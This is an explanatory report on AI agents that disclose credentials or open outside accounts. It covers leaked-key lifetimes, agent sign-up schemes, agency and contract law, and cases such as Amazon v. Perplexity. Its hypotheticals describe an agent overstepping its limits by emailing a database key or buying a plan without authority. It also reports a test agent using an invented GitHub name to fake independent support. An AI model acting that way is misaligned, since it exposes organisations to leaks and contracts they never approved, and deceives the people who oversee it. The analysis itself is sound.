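Permissions have no natural unit, so the formula is mainly useful for comparing credentials that differ in one respect. It also shows when a disclosure is harmless. For example, an expired token on a public web page has no exposure, however many people can see it, if nobody used it before it expired.

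Suppose an API key leaks at 9 a.m. on Monday and the company revokes it at 9 a.m. on Thursday. The key is usable for 72 hours, at least 288 times as long as a token with the same permissions that leaks to the same people but expires after 15 minutes. Jones and Hardt recommend lifetimes of an hour or less for bearer tokens, and even a one-hour token would reduce the exposure by a factor of 72.

The key won't necessarily do 288 times the damage, because a program that watches for leaked keys could copy a customer list in the first few minutes, and the rest of the three days would then add little. Expiry helps most against slow recipients, such as a technician who opens the email the next morning, when the token no longer works.

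Credentials can vary even more in what they permit than in how long they last. Demir and colleagues found 119 working GitHub tokens that together gave access to 9,720 code repositories. Some gave access to none, and one gave access to 3,496. Owners may not know how much access their credentials give. A developer of software for radio transmitters used in drones and toys first told the researchers that the exposed credentials could only read public code, then checked and found that they gave full access.

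Once a credential is disclosed, the number of people who can obtain it is uncertain, because any recipient can pass it on. A credential emailed to one technician may be immediately available to everyone who can read the support desk's inbox.

### How long leaked secrets keep working

Three days would be a fast response compared with the available measurements. Demir and colleagues found that the working credentials in their study had been public for 12 months on average, or about 35,000 periods of 15 minutes, and some had been public for five years.

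This average probably differs from the typical life of a leaked key. The researchers started with credentials that still worked in September 2025 and traced them back through older copies of the same pages, so they missed keys that stopped working soon after they leaked. Only 42% of the Stripe payment keys they found still worked, for example, and they attribute the rest to owners having already revoked or replaced them. However, the method also understates the lifetimes of keys that went on working.

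GitGuardian took secrets that had worked when it found them in earlier years and tested them again.

| Year GitGuardian found the secret working | Share still working in the 2026 report |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

The 64% is a share of only those secrets leaked in 2022 that worked when GitGuardian first tested them. Even so, these are long lifetimes for public credentials. Owners had disabled 23% of the secrets found in 2025, but only 36% of those found in 2022. If the groups are comparable, an owner who doesn't revoke a leaked key fairly soon will probably leave it working for years.

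None of these studies measured keys that agents had emailed to a support desk. A private disclosure reaches fewer people than a public one, but a scanner like GitGuardian's won't find it and warn the owner, so the key could easily stay valid for just as long.

### Credentials that create other credentials

In the model, exposure ends when the leaked credential stops working. This is wrong if the recipient can use the credential to obtain another one. Suppose a token expires after 15 minutes but allows its holder to create API keys. The recipient needs only a minute to create a key with no expiry date, and that key keeps working after the token expires, until somebody notices and revokes it.

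Hardt describes refresh tokens as credentials for obtaining new access tokens when the old ones expire. A service that issues a refresh token sends it with the access token, so an agent that pastes the service's whole reply into a support chat discloses both. The access token's short life is then little protection if the recipient can use the refresh token to get a new one.

Some services also let a program exchange one token for another. Jones and colleagues note that the exchange does not closely link the two tokens, so revoking the original does not necessarily revoke the replacement. They also warn that if the service doesn't check who is asking, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

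Other credentials give access to places where more credentials are stored. Demir and colleagues found a key belonging to a bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The key gave full access to several of the bank's cloud services, including the one that stores its secrets. Even a token for a company's private code may expose more credentials, since GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored.

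Some credentials let whoever holds them create new keys and accounts or read other secrets. Disclosing one exposes everything the recipient could create or reach with it, and the exposure lasts until the last of those credentials stops working. A company that revokes the original after 72 hours still has to look for keys and accounts created in the meantime and replace any secrets the recipient could have read.

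### Why logging in is not usually disclosure

The operations agent sends a password to the survey company whenever it logs in to the survey tool, and an API key to the vendor whenever it queries the customer database. If sending a credential to an outsider always counted as disclosure, an agent would need separate authority to log in to almost anything.

The difference between using a credential and disclosing it is who receives it. The survey company runs the account and needs the password to check the login, so it is entitled to receive it. If the agent types the same password into a thief's copy of the login page, it has disclosed the password, even though it did the same thing. This is why Jones and Hardt require software to verify a server's identity before sending it a token.

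A genuine page can still be the wrong recipient for a credential. The new survey company may ask for the database key so that it can import customers, but the database vendor issued that key for a different service. Chen and colleagues define a leak as exposure to a recipient or channel that is neither declared by a skill nor required for what the skill is supposed to do. By that definition, giving the key to a survey company that openly asks for it might not be a leak. But the company's declaration doesn't give it a right to the key, which has to come from someone with authority over the database.

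The support desk is harder to classify because it belongs to the vendor whose servers already receive the key with every database query. The servers receive the key in order to check it, so querying the database is ordinary use. But emailing the key to the support desk gives a technician a readable copy, which they can use to act as the company. That is disclosure unless the company has agreed that support staff may hold its key. If the technician used a staff account instead, the vendor could tell from its logs who had done what.

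## What does an organisation take on when an agent opens an account?

The operations agent could instead sign up for a new survey service, which takes a few minutes and need not involve the database key or any other existing credential. But the company would then have a new supplier, a new login, probably a bill, and a copy of its customer list on the supplier's computers.

### Inside a sign-up

Most sign-ups have the same six steps, though some services reorder them or leave some out.

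The agent first claims an identity by entering a name, an email address and usually a company. The service uses these details to create a record that attributes the account to the company. The service controls this record, which may exist without anyone at the company knowing. The payments company Stripe (2026) has terms for a scheme that lets agents open accounts, which require everything a user or the user's agent provides to be complete and accurate. An agent that invents a job title to fill a required field breaks those terms.

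Next, the service sends a link or code to verify the email address or phone number. A correct response shows that whoever is signing up can read messages sent there, but not that they may act for the company. Stripe warns in *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform*, a guide for software platforms, that a contact email alone does not establish who owns an account. If the agent gives an employee's address, the employee will at least see the message. Nylas sells mailboxes for agents, so that the verification email goes to the agent and no person has to handle it. The service where the account was opened also keeps the address for password resets, so whoever controls the address can get into the account later.

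The agent then accepts the terms, and from that point the service will act as though it has a contract with the company, whether or not a court would agree. The service wrote that contract and can often change it. Stripe, for example, can change its terms for agent sign-ups at its own discretion.

A payment method gives the service standing permission to charge the company. The company can cancel only if someone there knows about the account.

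When an agent opens an account, the service issues credentials for it, and the agent decides where to store them unless other software does. Stripe Projects, for example, writes them to an unencrypted file on the developer's computer. When an agent uses it to open an account with the marketing service Klaviyo, Stripe Projects writes a private API key to that file.

Last, the agent uploads data, in this case the customer list. Klaviyo is built around profiles of people and records of what they do, so an agent setting it up may well start with customers' personal data. The supplier controls its copy. The company can ask the supplier to delete it, but can't easily check that the supplier has done so.

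### After the agent's session ends

Suppose the survey goes out on Friday and the agent's session ends. The account stays open.

Many companies keep a central directory of their staff and software, so that disabling one entry locks its holder out of every connected system. The survey account isn't in the directory, so its login still works after an administrator disables the agent there. NHI Mgmt Group, which writes about software identities, argues in its commentary *What breaks when an agent can sign itself up for third-party services?* that the first lasting record of such an account may be a key or a confirmation email that no person has reviewed. It says security teams often find out about the account only when nobody can say who authorised it, but gives no figures for how often this happens.

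If the agent chose a free trial that turns into a plan costing $50 a month, the company will pay $600 over the following year for a survey that took an afternoon. The finance department may not question such a small charge. The survey company also still has the customer list, and could be hacked long after everyone has forgotten the survey.

The account can also affect the company's reputation. If the agent emails a survey to people who have unsubscribed, they will blame the company named on it, and the service may suspend the account. Suspension from one service can also block access to others. Stripe, for example, bars anyone it has suspended from any of its services from using Stripe Projects.

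An account can also end up with no owner, for example if the agent kept the password only in its context and lost it when the session ended. The account goes on collecting responses and billing the card, but nobody can log in to it or is responsible for it. AgentMail, which also sells mailboxes for agents, lets an agent open a mailbox and ask a person to claim it later. If the claim fails because the person already has an AgentMail account, the agent may have to open another mailbox inside that account. AgentMail says the first one "stays behind", still receiving mail but unable to send any, unless somebody else claims it. If the agent had already used that address to sign up for other services, their password resets would go to a mailbox that nobody reads.

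### The recovery address

Many services let anyone who can read the recovery mailbox set a new password. Whoever controls that mailbox can therefore take over the account, regardless of whose name is on it or who pays for it.

Suppose the agent opens the survey account in the company's name and with its card, but gives the email address of the contractor who set the agent up. The contractor can reset the password and lock everyone else out. The company would then have to persuade the survey service that it is the real customer, and its best evidence might be a card statement.

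An address on the company's own domain is much safer than an outside mailbox, because the company's email administrator can usually open or recreate the mailbox even after the agent has gone. With an outside mailbox, control of the account passes to whoever can open the mailbox, and there may be no such person. Some services also require a code from a phone app, so access also depends on whoever has the phone.

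Accounts can depend on one another. Claude Mythos 5, for example, needed a free mailbox before it could register with PyPI. A company cleaning up after an agent therefore has to find the mailbox as well as the accounts opened with it, and should probably close the mailbox last.

### How account creation and credential disclosure lead to each other

A new account comes with new credentials, which the agent can then disclose. If the agent saves the survey service's key in a public code project, the company has leaked a key it did not know it had.

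Signing up may also require the agent to disclose an existing credential, such as the database key. A payment form may ask for a card number, which lets anyone who has it spend money, much as a key lets anyone who has it use a service.

Closing an account doesn't necessarily delete or cancel its credentials. When a user removes a service from a project, Stripe does not delete copies of the service's credentials already saved on the user's computer. In its guide for platforms, Stripe also warns against assuming that the supplier has cancelled those credentials.

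### Kinds of account

How much the company takes on depends on how much of the relationship already exists.

| Kind of account | What is new | Who can recover or close it |
|---|---|---|
| Account inside the company's own cloud | A separate set of resources and logins under an existing contract | The company's cloud administrators |
| Sub-account with an existing supplier | A login, and perhaps a fee for another user | The company's administrator for that supplier |
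| Free trial | A supplier, a set of terms and often a later charge | Whoever controls the recovery address |
| Account opened through an existing identity provider | A supplier and an account, but no new password | Whoever controls the existing login |
| Account under an invented name | A supplier that doesn't know who its customer is | Whoever controls the recovery address, which may be nobody |

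A program can create an Amazon Web Services account only from within an organisation's existing management account. An agent using this route can still run up a large bill, but the company's administrators can see the account from the start.

An identity provider is a service whose login people can use to sign in to other services, as with a "Sign in with Google" button. Amazon Web Services' *Sign up for Amazon (new)* describes how some customers can sign up with an existing Google or GitHub login. If the login belongs to the company, disabling it normally cuts off access to the new account, though the data and the charges remain. If it is an employee's personal login, the employee may keep access after leaving.

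These buttons can also lead an agent to open a new account by mistake when it meant to log in, because many services create an account whenever they can't match the login to an existing one. One sign-up can also create two accounts. Anyone who registers directly for Amazon Quick, an AI productivity tool, also gets an Amazon Web Services account that Amazon manages in the background.

An account opened under an invented name causes the organisation the most trouble later. AISI's test agent used an invented name on GitHub to make its code appear to have independent support. If an agent did this while working for a company, a search for the company's name would not find the account. To have the account closed, the company might have to explain to the service that the account holder is not a real person.

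### Schemes that let agents sign up

Until recently, an agent usually needed a person's help to open an account. The blog API Evangelist (2026) tried to automate getting API access at 36 providers. At 25 of them, a person still had to create the first token. API Evangelist later wrote that only one provider had a process that an agent could complete unaided.

Several companies set out to change this in 2026. In April, the hosting and network company Cloudflare (2026) announced a scheme designed with Stripe, which works as follows:

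1. A person logs in to Stripe and starts a project.
2. The agent looks through a catalogue of services and chooses one, such as a domain name from Cloudflare.
3. Stripe vouches for the person's identity. If the person's email address already has a Cloudflare account, Cloudflare asks the person to grant access to it. If not, Cloudflare creates an account automatically.
4. Cloudflare sends back credentials, which Stripe's software stores and the agent can use.
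5. For a paid service, Stripe also supplies a payment token that Cloudflare can charge, so the agent never sees the card number.

Oddly, the person gets an access request for an existing account but not for a new one. Cloudflare requires a person to accept its terms, but Stripe's command-line tool has an option that accepts a supplier's terms without prompting the user. In one of Stripe's own examples, a single command uses this option to add a monthly plan from the analytics company Amplitude. Agents run the same commands as people, so the person's only consent may be having let the agent use the tool.

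Stripe's terms treat the decision to add a service as acceptance of the supplier's terms, and make the user responsible for an agent's purchases even if the user did not authorise them. The contract is with "you, the individual", but that individual must be acting in a business or professional capacity. An employee could therefore become the customer for a service that the employer uses and pays for. Mestci's *Stripe* (2026), a report of a talk by the scheme's product lead, explains that the new account belongs to the developer, not to Stripe.

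Each supplier bills the payment method that the person has given Stripe, up to a default limit of $100 a month per supplier. Stripe now lists more than 60 suppliers, so the theoretical maximum is over $6,000 a month. The limit covers only spending, and Stripe advises platforms not to assume that reaching it will delete anything.

Closing everything down takes more than one command. Removing a resource, such as a database, permanently deletes it at the supplier. Unlinking the resource leaves it in place but stops Stripe from managing it. Forgetting the connection to the supplier also leaves the resources in place, and the supplier may not revoke its tokens. None of these commands closes the account, so the owner has to close it with the supplier.

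Stripe's advice varies with its audience. It tells platforms to get fresh approval before connecting a supplier, registering a payment method or creating a resource, and not to treat one approval as covering another. In its guide for agents, Stripe tells them to set up services in the catalogue through Stripe Projects instead of telling users to sign up manually. An agent that follows this guide will treat a request for a database as a reason to open an account.

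In June, Cloudflare (2026) added temporary accounts, which need no existing login. When an agent tries to publish a program without a login, Cloudflare's software displays a message about the temporary option. According to Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)*, if the agent takes that option, the software displays a notice that continuing means accepting Cloudflare's terms, creates the account and gives the agent a link for a person to claim it. If nobody claims it within 60 minutes, Cloudflare deletes the account and everything published from it.

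Consent is weak here as well. Cloudflare's sample instruction to the agent ends with "Do not ask me questions", so the person may never see the notice. But there is no payment step, and an account that nobody claims closes automatically. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Introduces Temporary Accounts for Autonomous Worker Deployment* (2026) credits the design with limiting the risks of abandoned resources. The main weakness is the claim link, which gives ownership of the account to the first person who opens the link and logs in. An agent that pastes the link into a public chat has disclosed a bearer credential for the whole account.

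Another scheme, auth.md, lets any website publish instructions on how agents can register. WorkOS's *Agent Registration with Auth.md* (2026), from a company that sells login software, describes two ways to establish who the agent works for. In one, the company that runs the agent signs a statement that the agent is acting for a particular user, and the website finds or creates that user's account. In the other, the website gives the user a six-digit code, and the user gives it to the agent, which sends it back.

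A website can also let an agent start anonymously. WorkOS's *Agent Registration* recommends giving such an agent only limited permissions until a person claims it. WorkOS warns websites that run their own claim page to show the claim code only to logged-in users, because otherwise anyone who could reach the page could claim the agent. Auth.md includes a way to revoke the agent's access but leaves payment to each website.

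Telnyx, which sells phone and messaging services, deals with the ownership problem by owning the trial account itself. An agent signs up with its own mailbox, reads the verification message and solves a maths puzzle that Telnyx says only a language model can reliably solve. The agent then gets a trial account with limited funds. Full identity checks come later, when an owner links a real email address.

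### The case for easy sign-up

Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque, in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, argue that a login page annoys a developer who is working alongside an agent, but stops an agent that is working in the background. That agent may then take its work to another provider. Agents also work by trial and error, so they benefit from having somewhere cheap to publish a program, check it and discard it. Banna, in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, adds that agents can now write software on their own but still struggle to open the accounts that the software needs. Cloudflare and Stripe profit from new accounts, so their support for easy sign-up is unsurprising, but developers who have had to copy keys between websites will probably agree with them.

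Registration schemes designed for agents can also improve security by giving each agent its own credential, with its own permissions and a way to revoke it. According to a 2026 draft filed with the IETF, the internet standards body, the person who creates an agent is typically not the person authorised to issue credentials for the services it will use. In practice, all of an organisation's agents therefore share one credential, and the service can't tell which agent did what. NHI Mgmt Group warns that where services don't support registration by agents, teams push their agents through sign-up pages meant for people. Stripe's payment tokens and spending limits also fit South and colleagues' advice not to rely on the agent to keep to a budget.

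An inconvenient sign-up gives people a chance to object. An employee who has to ask for the company card will probably have to explain what it is for, and a colleague may point out that the company already pays for a survey tool. An agent with a catalogue and a payment token can add a supplier without that conversation. A spending limit reduces the bill but doesn't limit how many suppliers hold the customer list.

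Some services make registration easy but leave more consequential steps to people. For example, Agent Analytics lets agents register through auth.md but keeps billing, dangerous account changes and raw API key management in a dashboard that a person controls. It doesn't offer useful access to anonymous agents, because analytics data can be sensitive.

An agent may not need a new account if its user already has one. In Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent*, users log in on a company's own page and choose whether their agent may view the account, make changes or both. If the organisation's existing survey tool offered something similar, an employee with an account there could let the operations agent send Friday's survey without giving it the administrator's password or taking on another supplier.

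## Is an organisation legally bound by what its AI agent signs up to?

Suppose the new survey service has no free trial. To get the survey out by Friday, the operations agent chooses a plan at $50 a month with a one-year commitment, enters the company's card number and clicks "I agree". Under company policy, only the procurement department can buy software, so the manager who asked for the survey had no power to approve the purchase. The service now expects $600 from the company, although nobody with the authority to spend it agreed to the plan.

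The company would probably have to pay if the agent used a company email address and card. Courts have decided very few cases about AI agents, so a judge would have to reason from the rules for human employees and from statutes about simpler machines.

### Actual, implied and apparent authority

Agency law determines when one person's acts legally bind another. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarised the US rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). The Restatement is not law, but US courts often follow it. English law is broadly similar. "Authority" here means the power to change someone else's legal position, for example by making a contract in their name.

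An employee has *actual authority* to take a step if the employee reasonably believes, from what the employer has said or done, that the employer wants it taken. Some of this authority is *express*, as when a manager says "buy the $50 plan". The rest is *implied* and covers steps that are necessary or incidental to the employer's objectives, as the employee reasonably understands them at the time. An employee told to run a survey can therefore email customers without asking about each message. This rule gives some support to the view that permission for a task covers its ordinary steps.

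Buying the plan might count as incidental if the company has no rule about purchases. It can't count as incidental if the employee knows that only procurement buys software, because the company has already said it doesn't want anyone else to. The manager can't pass on the power to buy software either, because the company never gave the manager that power.

*Apparent authority* binds a company when an outsider reasonably believes that someone can act for it, and that belief is traceable to something the company itself said or did. If a company gives someone the title "head of purchasing", a supplier can usually rely on the title, even if a private memo limits that person's purchases to $100. The person's own assurance is not enough, because otherwise anyone could bind any company by claiming to work there.

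### Why software is not a legal agent

Under the Restatement, an agent must be a person, meaning a human being or an organisation that can hold rights and obligations. Its commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions unexpectedly. Agency requires both sides to consent. The agent owes the principal loyalty and may have to pay damages for exceeding its authority. A language model has no legal capacity to consent and no money to pay damages.

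Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, describe an argument that the law must recognise an AI agent as an agent in the legal sense, because otherwise its acts could not bind the people behind it. US law has mostly avoided this problem by treating the software's acts as the user's own. Under the official comments to the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, or UETA (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999), an electronic agent is a tool, and the person who employs it is generally responsible for the results.

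Treating the software as a tool can be harsher on the company than treating it as an employee. An employer can sometimes get out of a contract because an employee exceeded their authority, but a company can't make that argument about a tool.

The company can still dispute whose tool the agent was. If the agent was the manager's tool, then in law the manager clicked "I agree", and the company can argue that the manager had no authority to accept the terms. This argument is much weaker if the company installed the agent, gave it a payment card and set it to work for several departments.

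The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws accepted that the comparison with tools might not always hold. In its comments, it allowed that artificial intelligence might produce programs able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. It did not settle whether the user of such a program should be more or less responsible for it.

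### Statutes on contracts made by machines

Every US state except New York has adopted UETA, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. Under Minnesota's version of section 14, *Automated Transactions* in the Minnesota Statutes, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The survey company's sign-up page is automated too, so the operations agent's purchase could be a contract that neither the survey company nor the agent's user knew about.

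The company therefore can't escape the terms merely by showing that no employee read them. But section 14 doesn't establish that this click was the company's act. UETA's prefatory note says that a machine's acts will bind its user whether or not a person reviewed the transaction, but it leaves the attribution of a record to other law. UETA also applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically. A court can infer that agreement from the circumstances, but if the only evidence is the agent's conduct, the court must first decide whether that conduct counts as the company's.

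The federal *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (US Congress, 2000), or E-SIGN, forbids courts to deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the law attributes the agent's action to the person the contract would bind. As under UETA, the survey company can answer the objection that a machine clicked, but it must still show that the click is attributable to its customer.

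UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, went further in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. Under the model law, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system, and that person can't avoid attribution solely because the result was surprising.

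The Model Law also prevents the other party from relying on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. This exception is unlikely to cover the purchase of a single $50 plan. If the agent bought 10,000 licences for a company with 40 employees, the survey service should probably have checked that the company intended the purchase.

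### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot comes from Canada and concerned a few hundred dollars. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not give these refunds after travel. Moffatt flew and applied, and Air Canada refused.

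In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. As the tribunal understood it, Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It added that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another.

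The ruling is useful against a company that blames its software, but it doesn't decide whether the operations agent's click made a contract. Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and he had relied on its answers. The tribunal did not decide whether a chatbot can accept terms on a company's behalf, or what happens when software exceeds its instructions. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts.

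The survey service might still make a similar argument. Many sign-up forms include a box that says "I have authority to accept these terms for my organisation". If the agent ticks it, the tick can't create apparent authority, because the assurance comes from the agent, not the company. But the service could argue that the company carelessly let its software make a false statement, and seek compensation for what it lost by believing the statement.

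### Who pays for the survey plan

The survey service would probably argue first that the agent was the company's tool and, if that failed, that the manager had apparent authority. Both arguments depend on how far the company's own conduct made the purchase look genuine.

| What the service received | Does the company probably owe the $600? |
|---|---|
| A company email address and the company's card | Yes |
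| A company email address, with an invoice to follow | Unclear, since even an intern has an address |
| An outside contractor's email address and no card | No, unless the company later accepts the contract |
| A message from the agent that nobody had approved the purchase | No, since the service had reason to doubt it |

The card matters because companies don't normally give one to someone who isn't allowed to buy anything. The service provider has never seen the internal procurement policy, so the policy matters much less.

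Even if the purchase didn't bind the company on Wednesday, the company can *ratify* it later, and the contract then takes effect as if the company had authorised it from the start. A director could write to the service and accept the plan. The company could also ratify by conduct, for example by continuing to use the account after learning what the agent did. It has to know the important facts first, so one automatic card payment that nobody noticed is poor evidence of ratification. A year of payments that the finance department checked and approved would be much better evidence. The company can't ratify only part of the contract, so it can't keep the survey tool and reject the fee.

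Ratification is technically difficult here because the Restatement allows it for something done by a person who acted, or claimed to act, as an agent, and software can't be such a person. A court could avoid this problem by treating the manager as the person who acted, or by finding that the company itself agreed to the contract when it kept using the account.

If the company doesn't want the plan, it should tell the service promptly, stop using the account and dispute the charge. It can deny that there was a contract if the purchase never bound it, but otherwise refusing to pay is a breach, and the service can claim damages. In either case, the company may have to pay a reasonable price for what it used, since it did get its survey out on Friday. It also can't count on a cooling-off period, because the general right under EU law to withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days applies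 only to consumers.

A company that has to pay may try to recover the money from someone else. Employees who exceed their authority can be liable to their employer for the loss, but this manager only asked for a survey and may not have known that the agent could spend money. The company may also try to recover the money from the firm that supplied the agent, but software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability, often to less than a lawsuit would cost.

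If the company doesn't have to pay, the survey service bears the loss. If a human had falsely claimed to represent the company, the service could sue that person for breaching an implied promise that they had authority. It can't sue a language model, and the manager made no such promise. Neither side is likely to go to court over $600, which may be one reason so few rulings exist. The result will therefore usually depend on whether the service has already charged the card and whether the bank reverses the payment.

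A service can settle some of these questions in its terms, as Stripe does for unauthorised purchases by agents, but those terms help only if someone with authority accepted them. Stripe's contract is with the individual developer, so the developer might owe the money personally.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* examines who is responsible when a purchasing agent makes a mistake, and concludes that existing US laws on online transactions, including UETA, apply. UETA's rule on errors protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's machine, if the machine gave no chance to correct it. The manager never visited the survey company's website, so a court would have to stretch the rule to cover an error by the manager's own software.

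### Terms on shared logins and automated sign-up

The agent may also break a service's rules by signing up. GitHub's terms have long required a human to create each account and barred accounts registered by bots, although a person can set up a "machine account" and take responsibility for it. The terms also forbid several people from sharing a login.

An agent that uses someone's password may break a rule against sharing, depending on how the rule is worded. If the agent is only a tool, an administrator who lets it log in with their password hasn't shared that password with another person. In the survey example, though, the agent would take the administrator's password from the vault to do the manager's work, so two people would be using one login, whether or not an agent entered the password.

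A company that breaks such a term may lose its account or face a claim for damages. It probably could not avoid the fee by arguing that its agent broke the rules. Service providers have sometimes gone further and tried to treat unwanted access as computer crime. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* cites the US Supreme Court's warning in *Van Buren v. United States* that, if every breach of a website's terms were a crime, the law would cover "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

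### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The leading dispute over agents that use a customer's login, between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, began with accounts that Perplexity managed itself. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon discovered in November 2024 that Perplexity was using these Amazon Prime accounts to buy goods for its subscribers, allegedly against the Prime terms. Perplexity agreed to stop.

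In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser whose AI assistant can shop on Amazon while the customer is logged in. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and use only the public parts of the site, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains. In a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon (2025) accused it of disguising Comet as Google Chrome, an ordinary browser. Amazon sued that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent.

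Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon an order on March 9, 2026, barring Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. The judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company had kept using Facebook members' accounts, with their permission, after Facebook told it to stop. On this reasoning, customers can't override a website's refusal of access by giving someone else their login. The Ninth Circuit paused the order within days, before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

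On August 4, the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. The CFAA applies to whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation, so the judges had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. They concluded that the customer was, using the assistant as a tool. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the technical details they relied on. Comet runs on the customer's own computer, which requests and displays Amazon's pages. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions about where to click, but on the evidence before the court, those servers never contacted Amazon's directly.

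In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomes the decision but stresses that it is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, including in tort (the law of civil wrongs). They also worried that Amazon's theory could criminalise ordinary people who use agents.

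Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the ruling gives AI developers some protection. Their customers may have less. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users, since they are the ones accessing the site. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. By the same reasoning, if the operations agent logs in to a website that forbids agents, the website owner's complaint may be against the company that uses the agent.

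Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case went back to the district court. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law than on hacking law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling was limited to the evidence the judges had, so different facts about how Comet works could lead to a different result.

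That same weekend, Amazon began blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon also told reporters that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Even if Meta is right, that doesn't address Amazon's other objection, that Muse fails to identify itself.

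### Differences between countries and open questions

Courts elsewhere have also focused on the people who use or program the computer. In a 2012 dispute over an online flight booking, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a computer-generated declaration comes from the person using the computer. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a case in which trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges examined what its programmer knew and intended, because the program could only do what the programmer had written.

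That test would be hard to apply to the operations agent. Nobody wrote a rule telling it to buy a survey plan, and the model's developer has probably never heard of the company. A court could instead examine what the manager knew or, as under the UNCITRAL Model Law, what the survey service knew. New York courts would have to decide such a case without UETA, using E-SIGN, state law and ordinary contract principles.

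The Ninth Circuit observed that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents. It described Comet as a tool partly because of evidence that the assistant can't operate wholly independently. An agent that works for days on its developer's servers, choosing suppliers its user has never heard of, would be a harder case. Goldman expects that a developer will become the legally relevant actor if it does enough of the work, but the court did not say how much is enough.

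### When a company must report a disclosed credential

A company may also have to tell a regulator that its agent has disclosed a credential. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that discovers a breach of personal data must notify the regulator within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. An API key is not usually personal data, so the duty depends on what the key gives access to. A key to a weather service would probably not trigger it. If the operations agent emails the database key to a support desk, the company has to find out quickly whether anyone used it to read customers' records.

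US breach laws vary by state. California's counts a username or email address as personal information when it comes with a password that would open an online account. If an agent sends a stranger a list of customers' usernames and passwords, the company could therefore have to notify those customers, even if the stranger never tries to log in.

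## Does permission for a task cover these two steps?

Whether the company owes the survey service $600 is a separate question from whether the operations agent was allowed to buy the plan. Even if a court orders the company to pay, the company can still maintain that the agent exceeded its authority.

The manager's request for a survey by Friday did not cover opening the account or emailing the key, even though either step might have produced the survey on time.

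### The argument for separate authority

An agent has separate authority for a step when an entitled person has permitted that step, or that type of step, so the agent doesn't have to infer permission from the task. The case for requiring it here has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A grant for a task covers the goal and the means that the person giving it could have expected.
2. Disclosing a credential or opening an external account creates a power or obligation that someone else holds or that outlasts the task.
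3. A person who asks only for a result has not shown, by asking, that they expect the agent to create powers or obligations of this kind.
4. An agent cannot enlarge its own grant by choosing a different route to the goal.
5. Permission for the task therefore covers neither step, and the agent needs separate authority for each.

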